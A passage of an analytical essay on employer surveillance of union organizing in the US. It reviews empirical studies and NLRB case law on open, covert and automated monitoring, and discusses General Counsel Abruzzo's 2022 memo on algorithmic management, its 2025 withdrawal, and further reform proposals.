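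In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared union campaigns at Amazon, at Starbucks and among graduate workers at Boston University. They collected 142 documents, including press reports, organizers' accounts, academic work and labor board files, and sorted employers' uses of technology against the unions into four categories. Surveillance includes predicting organizing as well as watching it. Spacing is using technology, or rules about technology, to stop workers from talking to one another. Screaming is flooding workers with anti-union messages through apps and email that they need for their jobs. Scabbing is using software to replace the labor of union supporters or strikers, for instance by sending orders to another warehouse. The researchers dropped a fifth category, stalling, because they found it clearly only at Amazon.

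Surveillance was the most common of the four in every campaign, with 33 instances in all. These numbers depend on what journalists and organizers chose to write about, so they don't measure how often employers do these things. Reiber and colleagues also acknowledge that they deliberately left out employers' side of the story, that one of them had helped organize the Boston University drive, and that they picked campaigns in which earlier reporting had already found that technology mattered.

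The most useful part of their paper shows how monitoring made the companies' other tactics easier to target. Starbucks baristas work in small, scattered stores, so they organized on social media, where the company's media relations staff tracked the likes, shares and comments on union posts. At Amazon, the cameras that enforced distancing during the pandemic also let managers see who was standing near whom.

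Yet Starbucks workers had unionized about 550 stores by the time the paper appeared, and the graduate workers in Boston won a first contract. The paper documents what employers do with technology but does not measure how much difference it made.

### What workers say about monitoring

*Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024), by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University for Equitable Growth, draws on a YouGov survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,273 US workers in July 2024. Sixty-eight percent reported at least one form of electronic monitoring, including cameras (45 percent), productivity tracking (37 percent) and location tracking (27 percent).

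Most of this monitoring had no evident connection with unions. When he asked monitored workers what it was for, the most common answer was health and safety (42 percent), but 18 percent thought their employer used it to discourage people from discussing problems at work. That second answer comes closest to describing a chilling effect. Of the workers who strongly agreed that monitoring served this purpose, 67 percent said they had to work faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. The difference persisted after he adjusted for the characteristics of workers and workplaces. He found no such link where workers thought monitoring was meant to help them.

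Hertel-Fernandez points out that these are perceptions. Some workers don't know their employer monitors them, and others imagine monitoring that isn't there. He did not ask whether monitoring had changed anyone's willingness to organize, and he left its effect on collective action to later research.

His second survey, in January and February 2025, covered 1,634 union members. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that 38 percent knew of at least one clause about monitoring in their contract, most often one requiring the employer to tell workers about new tools. Another 42 percent didn't know whether they had one. Members with such clauses were more likely to say that they understood the technology and had a say in it. The clauses may not have caused this difference, because more engaged members are also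 more likely to know what is in their contract. If the clauses do help, though, monitoring gives workers a reason to want a union.

### How monitoring might deter a union drive

There are several ways in which monitoring might discourage organizing, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The simplest way monitoring can discourage organizing is by making workers fear that the employer will learn who supports the union and punish them. At Boston University, the administration required graduate workers who were not on strike to confirm online each week that they had worked, and withheld pay from those who didn't. It had first planned to have professors and administrators report the strikers, but a sympathetic professor might have left someone out. The online form removed that possibility. Reiber and colleagues note that the university once emailed out the names of people who had not filled it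 in.

Workers who believe they are being monitored can be afraid to organize even if no one is monitoring them. Monitoring they don't know about doesn't create this fear, so while warehouse workers were unaware of Atlas, it could have affected organizing only through what managers did in response, such as sending a team to the site. Now that the press has published details, Atlas may deter workers directly, including some at warehouses that Amazon rates as low-risk.

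Union drives spread through conversation, and an employer that can see where everyone is can also keep workers apart. In Seattle, Starbucks moved workers among three stores after one of them petitioned for an election. Fairwork, a research team at Oxford University, found that workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses in Britain felt more isolated, but that problems with representation there predated the robots. 404 Media's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Isolate Workers and Hinder Union Organizing, New Report Finds* emphasized the effect on union drives. Some of the isolation comes from the robots themselves, though, so workers might feel nearly as isolated in a warehouse with the same layout and no tracking.

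Software can also divide people who work side by side. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024) quotes a Reddit post about employers who compare each worker's speed with the average. Anyone who speeds up to stay safe raises the average for the rest, which gives co-workers a reason to resent each other.

Monitoring can also discourage organizing by leaving workers less time to talk. The Senate HELP Committee, which is responsible for labor matters, found in an investigation that Amazon requires its warehouse workers to limit the time when they are not actively completing a task, tracks them daily, and disciplines them for moving too slowly. Under a system like this, two people who stop for five minutes to talk about a union each lose five minutes of recorded work. That loss can discourage them from talking even if they don't fear that anyone will find out what they said, and a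 union drive needs a great many conversations. In Hertel-Fernandez's first survey, 46 percent of workers whose employers tracked their productivity "all the time" said that they worked too fast for their health or safety, compared with 15 percent of those whose employers never did. Workers under that much pressure probably talk less, but he didn't ask about that.

Finally, constant monitoring can supply pretexts for discipline, meaning stated reasons that hide the real one. If software records every pause and missed target, nearly everyone will have broken some rule. A manager who wants to get rid of an organizer can find a real violation in her record and enforce a rule that he ignores for other people. Slack-cutting in Bessemer shows that Amazon could loosen enforcement when it chose, so it could also tighten it.

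The survey evidence doesn't show that pretexts have made firings more common. Bronfenbrenner found that employers fired union activists in 14 percent of elections from 2016 to 2021, down from 34 percent in the earlier survey. The shift toward friendlier employers may explain much of the drop. In elections where employers did fire activists, they fired an average of 3.7, up from 2.4.

### Does monitoring come first?

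Even a clear correlation between monitoring and failed union drives would not show which caused the other. Monitoring might deter organizing or provoke it, or employers might start monitoring because organizing has begun.

There are signs that monitoring provokes organizing. Wiggin found that stress from Amazon's tracking led Bessemer workers to the Facebook groups where they compared grievances and shared ways to get around the system. The complaints about the pace of work that Amazon recorded in Riverside were also partly about monitoring, because employers need tracking to enforce a quota strictly. In the 2024 survey, 85 percent of unionized workers reported being monitored, compared with 64 percent of other workers. That could mean that monitored workers are more likely to join unions, but union members may also know more about the technology around them, and monitoring is more common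 at large employers.

Employers also step up monitoring where they see a threat. Bronfenbrenner made a similar point to explain why the harshest tactics were no longer associated with much lower win rates. She thought employers could by then often defeat a union without those tactics, and saved them for drives that had a good chance of winning. If so, comparing watched elections with unwatched ones makes surveillance look less harmful than it is, because the watched drives were stronger to begin with. The comparison can also make surveillance look more harmful than it is, because an employer that installs cameras probably also hires consultants and threatens to close the plant, and the threats may have caused the harm attributed to the cameras.

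The cleanest test would be an experiment in which a company introduced monitoring at randomly chosen sites and researchers counted union drives at all its sites. Drives are rare, so the company would need a lot of sites. If 2 percent of unmonitored sites saw a drive each year and monitoring cut that to 1 percent, a one-year study would need roughly 2,300 sites of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Starbucks, with about 9,000 company-owned US stores, is big enough, but Whole Foods had only 510 stores at the time of its heat map. An employer has little reason to agree to such a study, since the result could be used as evidence against the company.

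A more realistic design would use a rollout whose timing had nothing to do with unions, such as new scheduling software that reached one region in March and another in October. Researchers could compare the change in organizing at the early sites with the change over the same months at the late ones. They would also need to check the trend before the rollout, because if organizing had already been rising at the early sites, the company probably put the software where it expected organizing.

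Counting union drives would not separate deterrence from provocation, because the two could cancel out. Monitoring might make more workers want a union but fewer dare to ask for one, leaving the number of drives unchanged. Researchers would need to ask workers in confidence whether they want a union, then count how many sign union cards. If monitoring has a chilling effect, the gap between the two numbers would widen. Outsiders whom workers trust would have to conduct the interviews, as Getman and his colleagues did in the 1970s. Bronfenbrenner considered interviewing workers but concluded that many would be too afraid of their employer to answer freely.

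To separate fear from the other mechanisms, researchers would need a case where workers' knowledge of the monitoring changes but the monitoring stays the same. State laws that require employers to tell workers about monitoring come close to creating one. If organizing fell at monitored workplaces after such a law took effect, and the technology had not changed, fear would be the most likely reason. That result would complicate Frerick and colleagues' proposal that the labor board make disclosure a condition of lawful surveillance, because notice without limits on the monitoring could frighten workers who had not known about it.

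## When does US labor law forbid an employer to watch organizing?

The General Counsel doesn't have to show that monitoring made anyone give up on the union, so the thin evidence on whether monitoring deters organizing matters less in a legal case than it might seem. Under Section 8(a)(1), the Board asks whether the employer's conduct would tend to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees in using their rights. It judges this from the circumstances and doesn't need testimony that anyone was frightened. Taken literally, that test would cover nearly all watching, since few employees are comfortable signing a union card in front of a manager. The Board has narrowed it with more specific rules, most of which depend on how the employer behaved before the organizing began.

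### Watching in the open

An employer may watch what employees do openly. The usual authority is *Metal Industries* (1980), a Board decision whose facts the Ninth Circuit describes in *Local Joint Executive Board of Las Vegas v. NLRB* (2008). Managers regularly stood in the employee parking lot at the end of the day to say goodbye and answer questions, and from there they also saw union activity. One made check marks on a clipboard as he watched. The Board dismissed the surveillance claim, holding that managers may observe public union activity, particularly on company premises, unless they "do something out of the ordinary". The manager normally carried the clipboard, so the Board did not think the check marks were unusual or coercive enough to matter.

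The basic rule that employers may watch open organizing is sensible, because people who hand out leaflets at a gate want to be seen, and a manager walking to his car can hardly avoid seeing them. The marks on the clipboard are harder to accept, because an employee leaving the lot couldn't tell whether they were about the union and might well have assumed they were.

### Out of the ordinary

The Board set out the limits of casual observation in a dispute at the Aladdin, a Las Vegas hotel and casino where unions began an open campaign in May 2003. On June 4, two off-duty employees were asking buffet servers in the staff dining room to sign union cards. Tracy Sapien, the vice-president of human resources, stood by the table for about two minutes. She then told the servers that a card was legally binding, told them how much union dues were, and left after about eight minutes. Two days later Stacey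 Briand, the director of human resources, walked up as Adelia Bueno, a housekeeper, was signing a card and told her not to sign things she wasn't sure about. The organizer sitting with her translated the warning because Bueno knew little English.

In *Aladdin Gaming, LLC* (2005), the NLRB considered two incidents in which managers interrupted union card signing in the Aladdin's dining room. An administrative law judge had found both unlawful, but two of the three Board members who heard the case reversed him. They held that an employer breaks the law when it observes union activity in a way that is "out of the ordinary" and thereby coercive. Relevant factors include how long the employer watches, how far it is from the employees, and whether it does anything else coercive while watching. The majority conceded that the interruptions might have been rude but found them lawful because managers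 often ate in the dining room, the card signing was in plain view, and Section 8(c) protected what the managers said.

The members also compared the Aladdin's conduct with earlier cases.

| Case | What managers or guards did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hawthorn (1967) | A foreman began sitting at employees' tables during coffee breaks | Unlawful |
| Metal Industries (1980) | Managers said goodbye in the parking lot, as they always had | Lawful |
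| Sands Hotel (1992) | Guards watched through binoculars from a hotel room | Unlawful |
| Teksid (1993) | A manager followed two union supporters into a locker room and stayed 5 to 10 minutes | Unlawful |
| Wal-Mart (2003) | A manager sat on a bench and watched leafleting for 30 minutes | Lawful |
| Aladdin (2005) | Managers approached card signers in a shared dining room | Lawful |

The cases mostly depend on whether managers had changed their habits. The foreman at Hawthorn only took a seat in a cafeteria, but he had moved from his usual place at the foremen's table during a union drive. The time spent watching explains little, since half an hour on a bench was lawful and ten minutes in a locker room was not.

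In applying the third factor, the Board looked only at coercion during the observation itself. In the same campaign, the Aladdin had interrogated employees, threatened to close the facility and unlawfully fired two people, and it did not contest the judge's findings on these violations. A housekeeper who had heard about the firings would probably have been more frightened by a visit from the director of human resources. The Board had considered that kind of context in a 1993 case against Tyson Foods, in which a company agent sat down in a break room to stop a union steward from talking to a colleague. There, the Board relied partly on an earlier meeting where senior officials had discussed isolating union supporters.

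The Ninth Circuit upheld the Aladdin decision in 2008 because it found the three-factor test "rational and consistent" with the Act, without deciding whether the test was the best reading. In 2024 the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes in this way, so a court might now examine the test more closely, whichever side challenged it.

Employers still lose under the test when they change their routines to watch a campaign. Managers at a rehabilitation center called Northeast started a Manager on Duty program that put them on the units during a union drive. According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), employees called it a "witch hunt". A staff member named Golden complained, and her superiors told her that the company was "trying to figure out who was for the Union and who wasn't". Northeast later fired her. The court agreed with the Board that managers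 had shown up at abnormal times and places to discourage union activity (Shawe Rosenthal, *D.C. Circuit Provides Guidance on Unlawful Surveillance Under the NLRA*). But the court also said that employers may investigate employees' views on unions if they don't use coercive means. An employer could cite that statement to defend a union-prediction system that employees never see.

### Photographs and recordings

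The Board is stricter when employers record employees' activity than when they only watch it. In *F.W. Woolworth Co.* (1993), off-duty employees in a labor dispute handed out leaflets outside a store and urged customers to shop elsewhere. They weren't blocking the doors, and they moved aside when a district manager asked them to, according to Quimbee's *F.W. Woolworth Co*, a case summary for law students. The company photographed and videotaped them anyway. The Board found this unlawful because "pictorial recordkeeping tends to create fear among employees of future reprisals". A photograph lets a manager identify participants months later, when deciding whom to promote.

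When a manager just looks at protected activity, the General Counsel must show that the looking was out of the ordinary. When the employer takes pictures of it, the employer must have a proper justification or it violates the Act. The 1998 appeals decision in *National Steel and Shipbuilding Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (FindLaw) lists some justifications that the Board has accepted: ordinary security cameras that happen to record protected activity, a reasonable basis for expecting misconduct on a picket line, and gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

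National Steel, a shipbuilder with about 3,000 employees, claimed all three. Seven unions had been holding rallies outside one of its gates at six each morning, typically drawing about 100 people. From February to May 1993, the company filmed the rallies with a camera on a nearby roof. It also put an industrial relations employee in the guard shack with a video camera and told him to tape any violence. He never had reason to, but the administrative law judge still found a violation, reasoning that "to carry the camera is to threaten its use".

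None of National Steel's justifications succeeded. Guards and fixed security cameras already covered the lot, so filming the rallies added little security. The company could not cite any non-strike misconduct between 1984 and the start of the filming. The Board held that an honest fear of violence wasn't enough without a "reasonable, objective basis" for it. The company then argued that the people at the rallies didn't seem to mind the camera and had even invited the local media. The court answered that the indifference of 100 committed union members didn't show how the other 2,900 employees felt. I think that reply is also a sufficient answer to the common argument that only people with something to hide object to cameras.

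In October the company installed a permanent camera on the roof with a microphone attached. The Board found the microphone unlawful even though it had never worked. The Board allowed the camera because the site already had video capability.

### Impression of surveillance

An employer can also break the law without watching anyone. The leading case is the NLRB's *Flexsteel Industries* (1993). Leroy Clark worked at a Flexsteel plant in New Paris, Indiana, during a union campaign, and was close to the personnel manager, Don McFarland. In December 1991 McFarland told Clark he had heard a rumor that Clark had started the campaign. A few weeks later he mentioned a rumor that Clark was passing out union cards. There was no evidence that McFarland had spied on him.

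The Board found that McFarland had unlawfully created an impression of surveillance. The Board's test is whether an employee would reasonably assume from the employer's statement that management was watching union activities. The General Counsel doesn't have to prove that managers saw anything, or that the employee was trying to keep his activity secret. The Board explained that employees should be able to take part in a campaign without fearing that managers are "peering over their shoulders" and noting who does what, and a false hint causes that fear as well as a true one. Frerick and colleagues note that in a 1996 case about a supervisor who pointed a video camera at workers, the Board likewise thought it didn't matter whether the camera had a tape in it.

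Board member Clifford Oviatt dissented on the rumors. Clark had already heard the first one from his co-workers, so Oviatt thought he would naturally conclude that McFarland had later heard the same gossip. Oviatt also relied on the two men's friendship, but the majority thought it made matters worse, since Clark would take the remark as a private warning: "Be careful. Management's watching you." I think Oviatt had the stronger argument about the first rumor, but not about the second, which concerned something specific that Clark was doing at the time. The Board also considered that McFarland had unlawfully questioned Clark in the same conversations.

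Later cases often depend on whether the manager says how they learned of the organizing. Labor Relations Update's *Employer Leaves Lasting Impression of Unlawful Surveillance* (2021) describes a decision that year about a hospital owned by Dignity Health. A supervisor told an employee that she knew about his union involvement without saying how, and the Board found a violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *Does Creating the Impression of Surveillance Violate Labor Law* recounts a case at a Cadillac dealership, where a manager told hourly employees which of them was the lead organizer. They had never talked openly with management about the campaign, so they inferred that someone had been spying. By contrast, Flexsteel's lawyers could cite an older case in which an employer had said that talk of a union was all over the hospital. That remark was lawful because it accused no one and suggested an obvious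 source.

The doctrine is hard to apply to a leaked prediction system, because the Board's test concerns what the employer says or does, and Amazon's warehouse workers learned about Atlas from journalists. Reading about a labor risk score in the news might frighten a worker as much as McFarland's remarks would, but the General Counsel would have no statement by a manager to prosecute.

### Watching that nobody notices

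If the harm of surveillance is fear, an employer that watches in secret might claim that it has harmed no one. Oviatt pointed out in *Flexsteel* that actual surveillance can occur without an impression of surveillance, and vice versa, so the lack of an impression doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law.

Employers lost the early cases, including the one about Fruehauf's detective. In 1944 a federal appeals court held in *NLRB v. Collins & Aikman* that an employer's surveillance of union activity violates the Act whether open or secret. The Board went further in 1949, saying that Section 7 rights include privacy in exercising them, free from employer "intermeddling, intrusion, or even knowledge". Wilma Liebman quoted that line in her dissent in *Aladdin*. The majority did not adopt it, but stressed that Sapien had stood openly by the table and that nobody had been lurking to overhear.

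These decisions make sense if "interfere" in Section 8(a)(1) covers more than frightening employees. Martin harmed the union while it still trusted him. An employer that secretly knows who the organizers are can move them to other shifts before they recruit anyone, and the organizers will think it was bad luck.

The modern factors don't suit covert monitoring very well. Distance and duration help the Board judge how a watcher would look to the people being watched, but they are of little use when someone is reading a log file at head office. The argument against covert monitoring therefore has to rest on the older rulings and on the phrase "out of the ordinary", which the Board also used in ruling against the guards' use of binoculars at the Sands.

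In practice the main obstacle to enforcement is finding out about the surveillance, because federal law doesn't require employers to disclose it, as Frerick and colleagues emphasize. The Act's six-month deadline for filing charges can sometimes be extended, however. In April 2026 the Board extended it for a postal worker whose union representative had repeatedly misled her about her grievances, according to a weekly case summary from the NLRB (2026). Her complaint was against her union, and one Board member thought she should have realized sooner, but a worker whose employer had hidden its monitoring could make a similar argument.

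### Existing systems turned on organizers

Most workplaces now have cameras and monitored email before any union appears, and an employer does not have to stop this monitoring when an organizing campaign begins. According to Frerick and colleagues, the Board allows monitoring practices adopted before workers started to organize, even if they later capture organizing. But the employer may not direct the system at people engaged in protected activity.

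An employer may not change its monitoring practices in order to watch organizing. A company that has always scanned its email for viruses and leaked customer data may keep doing so during a union drive, but it may not respond to the drive by adding "union" or an organizer's name to the search terms. Mignucci describes a manager who monitors email for hints of a campaign as a long-established example of an unfair labor practice. Similarly, a guard may review footage of the loading dock after a theft as part of his ordinary job, but not to see who took a leaflet.

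Employers can also keep some organizing off their systems. In October 2026, Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reported that the Board had upheld a Tesla rule restricting the use of company technology at a New York plant where employees were organizing. The Board applied a 2019 ruling that the previous General Counsel had wanted to revisit. Such rules give workers another reason to organize on their own phones and in online groups.

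It matters whether those groups are public or private. A manager who comes across a public page sees only what its members chose to show everyone, much as if they were leafleting at the gate. A closed group is more like a union meeting in someone's house. Under a test the Board used in 2019, which Mignucci quotes, an employer commits unlawful surveillance if it acts in an out-of-the-ordinary way "in order to observe union activity". That would seem to cover a manager who joins a closed group under a false name, and a company that assigns staff to read such groups, as Amazon reportedly did with dozens of mostly private ones on Facebook. The case is weaker if a member sends the manager a screenshot unprompted, because the employer has done nothing to get it. But if the manager then repeats the post to the person who wrote it without explaining how he saw it, he risks creating an impression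 of surveillance, as the supervisor at Dignity Health did.

### The covered camera

The main appeals ruling on workplace cameras and the impression of surveillance involved Stern Produce, a Phoenix wholesaler that had been the target of a union campaign since 2015. According to HR Policy Association's *Once Again, NLRB Scolded by Federal Court for Overstepping Authority*, the company's trucks had inside and outside cameras and systems that tracked their location and operation, and its handbooks told drivers about the monitoring. In July 2021 a driver named Jose Ruiz, whom the company knew to be pro-union, covered the camera facing him while he had lunch. A supervisor, who was watching the live video at headquarters according to the company's lawyers at Foley Hoag, texted Ruiz that covering the camera was against company rules.

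An administrative law judge ruled for the company, but the Board reversed the ruling in 2023. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Board found that the company had created an unlawful impression of surveillance by viewing the footage, even though Ruiz was not engaged in protected activity at the time. There is some basis for this reasoning, since a known union supporter who learns during his lunch break that a supervisor is watching him live could reasonably wonder how often this happens and whether it happens to everyone.

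In March 2024 the D.C. Circuit vacated the Board's decision. According to Justia's *Stern Produce Company, Inc. v. NLRB* (2024), the court found that Ruiz had no reason to think the company was monitoring him because of the union. He had received one text, and the manuals said emphatically that the company could monitor drivers at any time. The court called the Board's reasoning "nonsense". In *D.C. Circuit Rejects NLRB Surveillance Decision as “Nonsense”*, Stanevich, Ring and Beck, lawyers at Littler Mendelson, which represents employers, took that word as encouragement for employers to appeal.

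The result is probably right on its facts, because Ruiz was eating alone and the text was about the camera. Had the supervisor texted him about a conversation with another driver, or asked who was in the cab, the case would have looked more like *Flexsteel*. The weight the court gave to the manuals matters more for other workplaces. If a company tells its employees in writing that it may watch them at any time, they learn nothing new from a reminder that it is watching, and will find it hard to argue that the reminder made them suspect it was watching their union activity. The same court's Northeast decision, issued four days earlier, went the other way because managers had departed from their usual practice.

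### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

The Board issued few rulings in 2025, probably because it went ten months without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to decide cases. *New NLRB Attacking Historic Gains for Workers Under Biden-Era Board* (2026), an article by the electrical workers' union IBEW, describes the majority that followed as pro-employer. So far that majority has applied the surveillance rules without changing them.

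In July 2026 the Board ruled against Amazon over the conduct of two contracted security guards on Staten Island. One had stopped an employee from handing out union literature, confiscated the literature and watched the employee's union activities, and the other had created an impression of surveillance. The NLRB (2026) treated both guards as Amazon's agents, so hiring them through a contractor did not protect the company. The Board dismissed a claim that Amazon had unlawfully fired an employee, because the evidence did not show that an Amazon agent's hostility to the union had caused the firing.

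Three months earlier the same three members had decided a case involving Century Linen & Uniform, a company in upstate New York. They agreed that it had interrogated employees and threatened one with retaliation if he obeyed a Board subpoena. The majority affirmed the dismissal of a surveillance claim, but David Prouty would have found an unlawful impression of surveillance. Neither case involved software, and the Amazon guards acted much as guards did in the 1940s.

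### Monitoring that came first

Critics object most to how the doctrine treats monitoring that began before a campaign. The Board judges what is ordinary by the employer's own past behavior, so an employer that has always watched everything cannot exceed its ordinary monitoring. For example, two warehouses might have identical cameras in their break rooms, one having installed them in January for no particular reason and the other in June, a week after a supervisor heard talk of a union. Only the second has clearly violated the Act, although workers in both are equally visible to the cameras when they sit down to talk.

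Frerick and colleagues conclude that the doctrine gives employers an incentive to install intrusive surveillance early. Mignucci argues that software recording every movement can discourage organizing at least as much as a manager who reads email for hints of a campaign, yet the doctrine doesn't cover it because it is never out of the ordinary. There is little evidence that employers buy cameras early to get around labor law, and most probably have other reasons. The incentive would exist even so, and a company's lawyers could properly point it out. In 2022 the General Counsel proposed a different test to address the problem.

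Employers reply that safety and theft control only work if monitoring is constant. Nobody can predict when a pallet will fall or a driver will doze off, and a camera switched on after a theft has missed it. National Steel argued that violence at its gate occurs "instantaneously, with no warning", and the court did not dispute the general point. It ruled against the company because fixed cameras and guards already served that purpose. Employers can add that a system that records everyone all the time doesn't single anybody out. If a camera runs only when a manager thinks he needs it, he has to choose whom to film, and in many of the Board's cases managers chose union supporters.

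Safety and theft prevention are good reasons for a camera on a loading dock or one facing a truck driver on the road. They are weaker reasons for a camera in a break room, where there is little to steal and little risk of injury from falling objects. They also don't explain why an employer would need to keep months of footage from shifts when nothing happened, or to analyze who stood talking to whom. An employer that searched old footage for organizers would be using an existing system to monitor protected activity, which is unlawful no matter how early it bought the cameras. To challenge the search, however, the workers in the footage would first have to find out about it.

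## Does US labor law reach continuous, automated monitoring?

Monitoring that predates any organizing and applies to everyone mostly falls outside the Board's surveillance rules. *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (2022), a memo from General Counsel Jennifer Abruzzo to the regional offices, usually known as GC 23-02, proposed a test under which constant monitoring could be illegal even if the employer had never thought about unions. The memo also covered algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, times, rates or disciplines workers using data about them. An acting successor withdrew it a little over two years later, but it remains the most detailed attempt to apply the NLRA to such systems.

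### What Abruzzo considered illegal already

Abruzzo began with conduct that she thought the Board could already punish. Some of it was familiar from earlier surveillance cases: adding monitoring in response to organizing, searching existing systems for signs of organizing, or giving employees the impression of doing so. In one of her examples, a 2018 case, AdvancePierre Foods had reviewed break-room camera footage to see employees handing out union literature.

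Her other examples had more to do with managing workers than with watching them. An employer may not punish employees for protesting together about surveillance or a pace of work set by software. It may not isolate union supporters to stop them talking to colleagues, as Trus Joist MacMillan did by restricting an employee's movements. If an algorithm makes hiring or disciplinary decisions based on protected activity, the employer may be discriminating under Section 8(a)(3), and the software's supplier may be liable too. If the workers have a union, the employer must also bargain over tracking technology and how the employer uses the data. Anheuser-Busch broke that rule by installing surveillance cameras without bargaining first.

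She also reminded employers that, under a different statute, a company that buys technology to gather information about employees or a union in connection with a labor dispute must generally report the expense to the Department of Labor on Form LM-10.

Some of this was less settled than Abruzzo suggested. She wrote that employers break the law if they coercively question employees with personality tests designed to show how likely they are to want a union. In one of the two cases she cited, an employer had asked a job applicant about union membership. In the other, an employer had forced employees to show openly whether they supported a union. A test that infers union support from questions about temperament goes further than either case. Her claim about algorithms rested on a 1941 Supreme Court decision about refusing to hire union supporters. That decision seems easier to extend, since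 an employer that programs a computer to reject union supporters is still rejecting them.

### The proposed presumption

For monitoring that these precedents didn't reach, Abruzzo proposed a new test in four steps.

1. The General Counsel would have to show that the employer's monitoring and management methods, taken together, would tend to hinder or prevent protected activity by a reasonable employee. The Board would then presume a violation of Section 8(a)(1).
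2. The employer could answer by showing that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need, meaning that it could not meet the need in a way that did less damage to employees' rights.
3. If the employer succeeded, the Board would weigh its need against those rights.
4. If the employer's need weighed more, it could keep the practices, but it would have to tell employees what technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information. It could keep them secret only by proving that special circumstances required it.

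The main change is in the first step, where the General Counsel would not need to prove that the employer had departed from its routine or targeted a union. Abruzzo based this on older decisions. The Supreme Court had agreed with the Board that the right to organize includes a right to talk about organizing at the workplace, and courts had accepted that employees may keep their union activities confidential. She argued that monitoring that leaves workers no time to talk, or no way to talk unobserved, takes away both rights before a campaign can begin.

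The disclosure duty would apply only to practices that passed the earlier steps, so telling workers about an excessive system would not make it lawful. Abruzzo thought workers needed the information to decide where and when they could talk privately.

### A warehouse scanner

Suppose a warehouse gives every worker a handheld scanner that logs each gap between scans and shows supervisors which workers are standing near one another. The company introduced the scanners two years before anyone mentioned a union, and supervisors discipline workers with too much idle time. The company probably hasn't violated the Board's existing rules, unless a supervisor uses the records to find out who has been talking to an organizer.

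Under Abruzzo's test, the General Counsel would start with the scanner's combined effect. A worker who stops to ask a colleague about a union card creates records showing that both stopped working and that they were together. If either has been warned about idle time, the conversation could get that person fired. A reasonable employee might well put off the conversation, so the Board would presume a violation.

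The company would then have to justify both functions. It might say that it needs the idle-time log to find slow workers and jammed conveyors, and the location display to keep people away from forklifts. The location display would probably fail at this step, because forklift safety doesn't require a record of who stood beside whom. The scanner could sound an alarm when a forklift came close and store nothing. The idle-time log is harder to judge. The company could find slow workers by counting the items each one handles in a shift, without timing every pause. But if it showed that shift totals came too late to prevent missed deliveries, the Board might accept that it needed the log.

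The Board would then weigh that need against the workers' rights, but Abruzzo gave little guidance on how. She did not say how many recorded minutes are too many or how much weight to give faster deliveries. The company would probably have a better chance if it stopped logging during breaks and didn't punish short conversations. If it won, it would have to explain the log to the workers, so they would learn whether talking at lunch would leave a record.

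### The memo's withdrawal

Abruzzo could tell the regional offices which cases to pursue, and she ordered them to send cases about intrusive or abusive monitoring to the agency's Division of Advice in Washington. But a General Counsel's theory is not binding until the Board adopts it in a decision, and the Board is not known to have adopted this one.

President Trump fired Abruzzo in January 2025. In February the acting General Counsel, William Cowen, withdrew GC 23-02 along with a batch of her other memos. He cited the agency's growing backlog in the NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*, writing that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing." He did not argue that her reading of the Act was wrong. The precedents in the first half of her memo remain in force because they came from the Board and the courts. A worker can still file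 a charge over footage that a manager searched for leafleters, but the General Counsel no longer wants to argue that the constant filming was itself illegal.

### The General Counsel and the Board in 2026

Crystal Carey took office as General Counsel on January 7, 2026. Her February memo, *Case Handling Guidance* (2026), confirmed that Cowen's withdrawals stood. It also told the regions that a person who files a charge should be ready to present supporting evidence within two weeks. Under the memo, a region should not formally request evidence from the employer until it is satisfied that the worker's own evidence suggests a violation. This is a reasonable way to deal with a backlog, and it may not matter much to someone whose manager threatened her in front of witnesses. But it is a serious obstacle for a worker challenging the scanner, because the company holds the logs and settings.

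In August, Carey's *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) listed the precedents she wanted the Board to reconsider. The list covers severance agreements, dress codes and union dues, but not monitoring or AI. She noted that the list was not a complete account of her positions, so the omission doesn't mean she has rejected Abruzzo's theory. She also chose not to require regions to send any category of case to the Division of Advice, so an unusual case about software is less likely to reach her senior lawyers.

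In 2018, as an associate at the law firm Morgan Lewis, Carey described Amazon's productivity tracking from the employer's side in a letter to the NLRB, which Mignucci quotes. She wrote that the system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Employers can use that fact, because it is harder to show that a worker was fired for organizing if no supervisor made the decision. But a letter Carey wrote for a client is weak evidence of what she would do as a prosecutor.

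The NLRB's *AI Use Case Inventory* (Gaston, 2026), a report to the White House budget office, covers the agency's own use of AI but not employers' systems.

The Board has enough votes to overturn precedent. By custom this takes at least three, and the law firm Jackson Lewis counted a 3–1 Republican majority after James Macy joined fellow Republicans James Murphy and Scott Mayer in August. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported that the new majority overturned precedent for the first time on September 23, rejecting tests that had given workers some leeway to lose their tempers during protected activity. However, nobody appears to have asked this Board to rule on constant automated monitoring.

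### Proposals that go further

Some scholars and advocates think Abruzzo asked for too little. In a 2025 article, Mignucci makes two main objections to the memo. The first is that employers could too easily prove a business need. Amazon, she suggests, could produce data showing that discipline by human managers would slow its deliveries. The second is that disclosure doesn't remove the obstacle to organizing, because workers who know exactly how the scanner times them still have no time to talk.

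The first objection assumes a lenient Board. Amazon would also have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and it could still lose when the Board balanced the interests. The second objection is stronger, because disclosure would do the least for workers who have the least time to talk.

Mignucci proposes making it an unfair labor practice for an employer to adopt algorithmic management without bargaining over it. Ordinarily an employer must bargain only with a union that has majority support. Under her proposal, the Board would order employers to bargain with their workers on this one subject even without such a union, and employers could use the software once the two sides had negotiated its effects. She would build on *Gissel*, a 1969 decision in which the Supreme Court let the Board order an employer to bargain when the employer's illegal conduct had made a fair election impossible.

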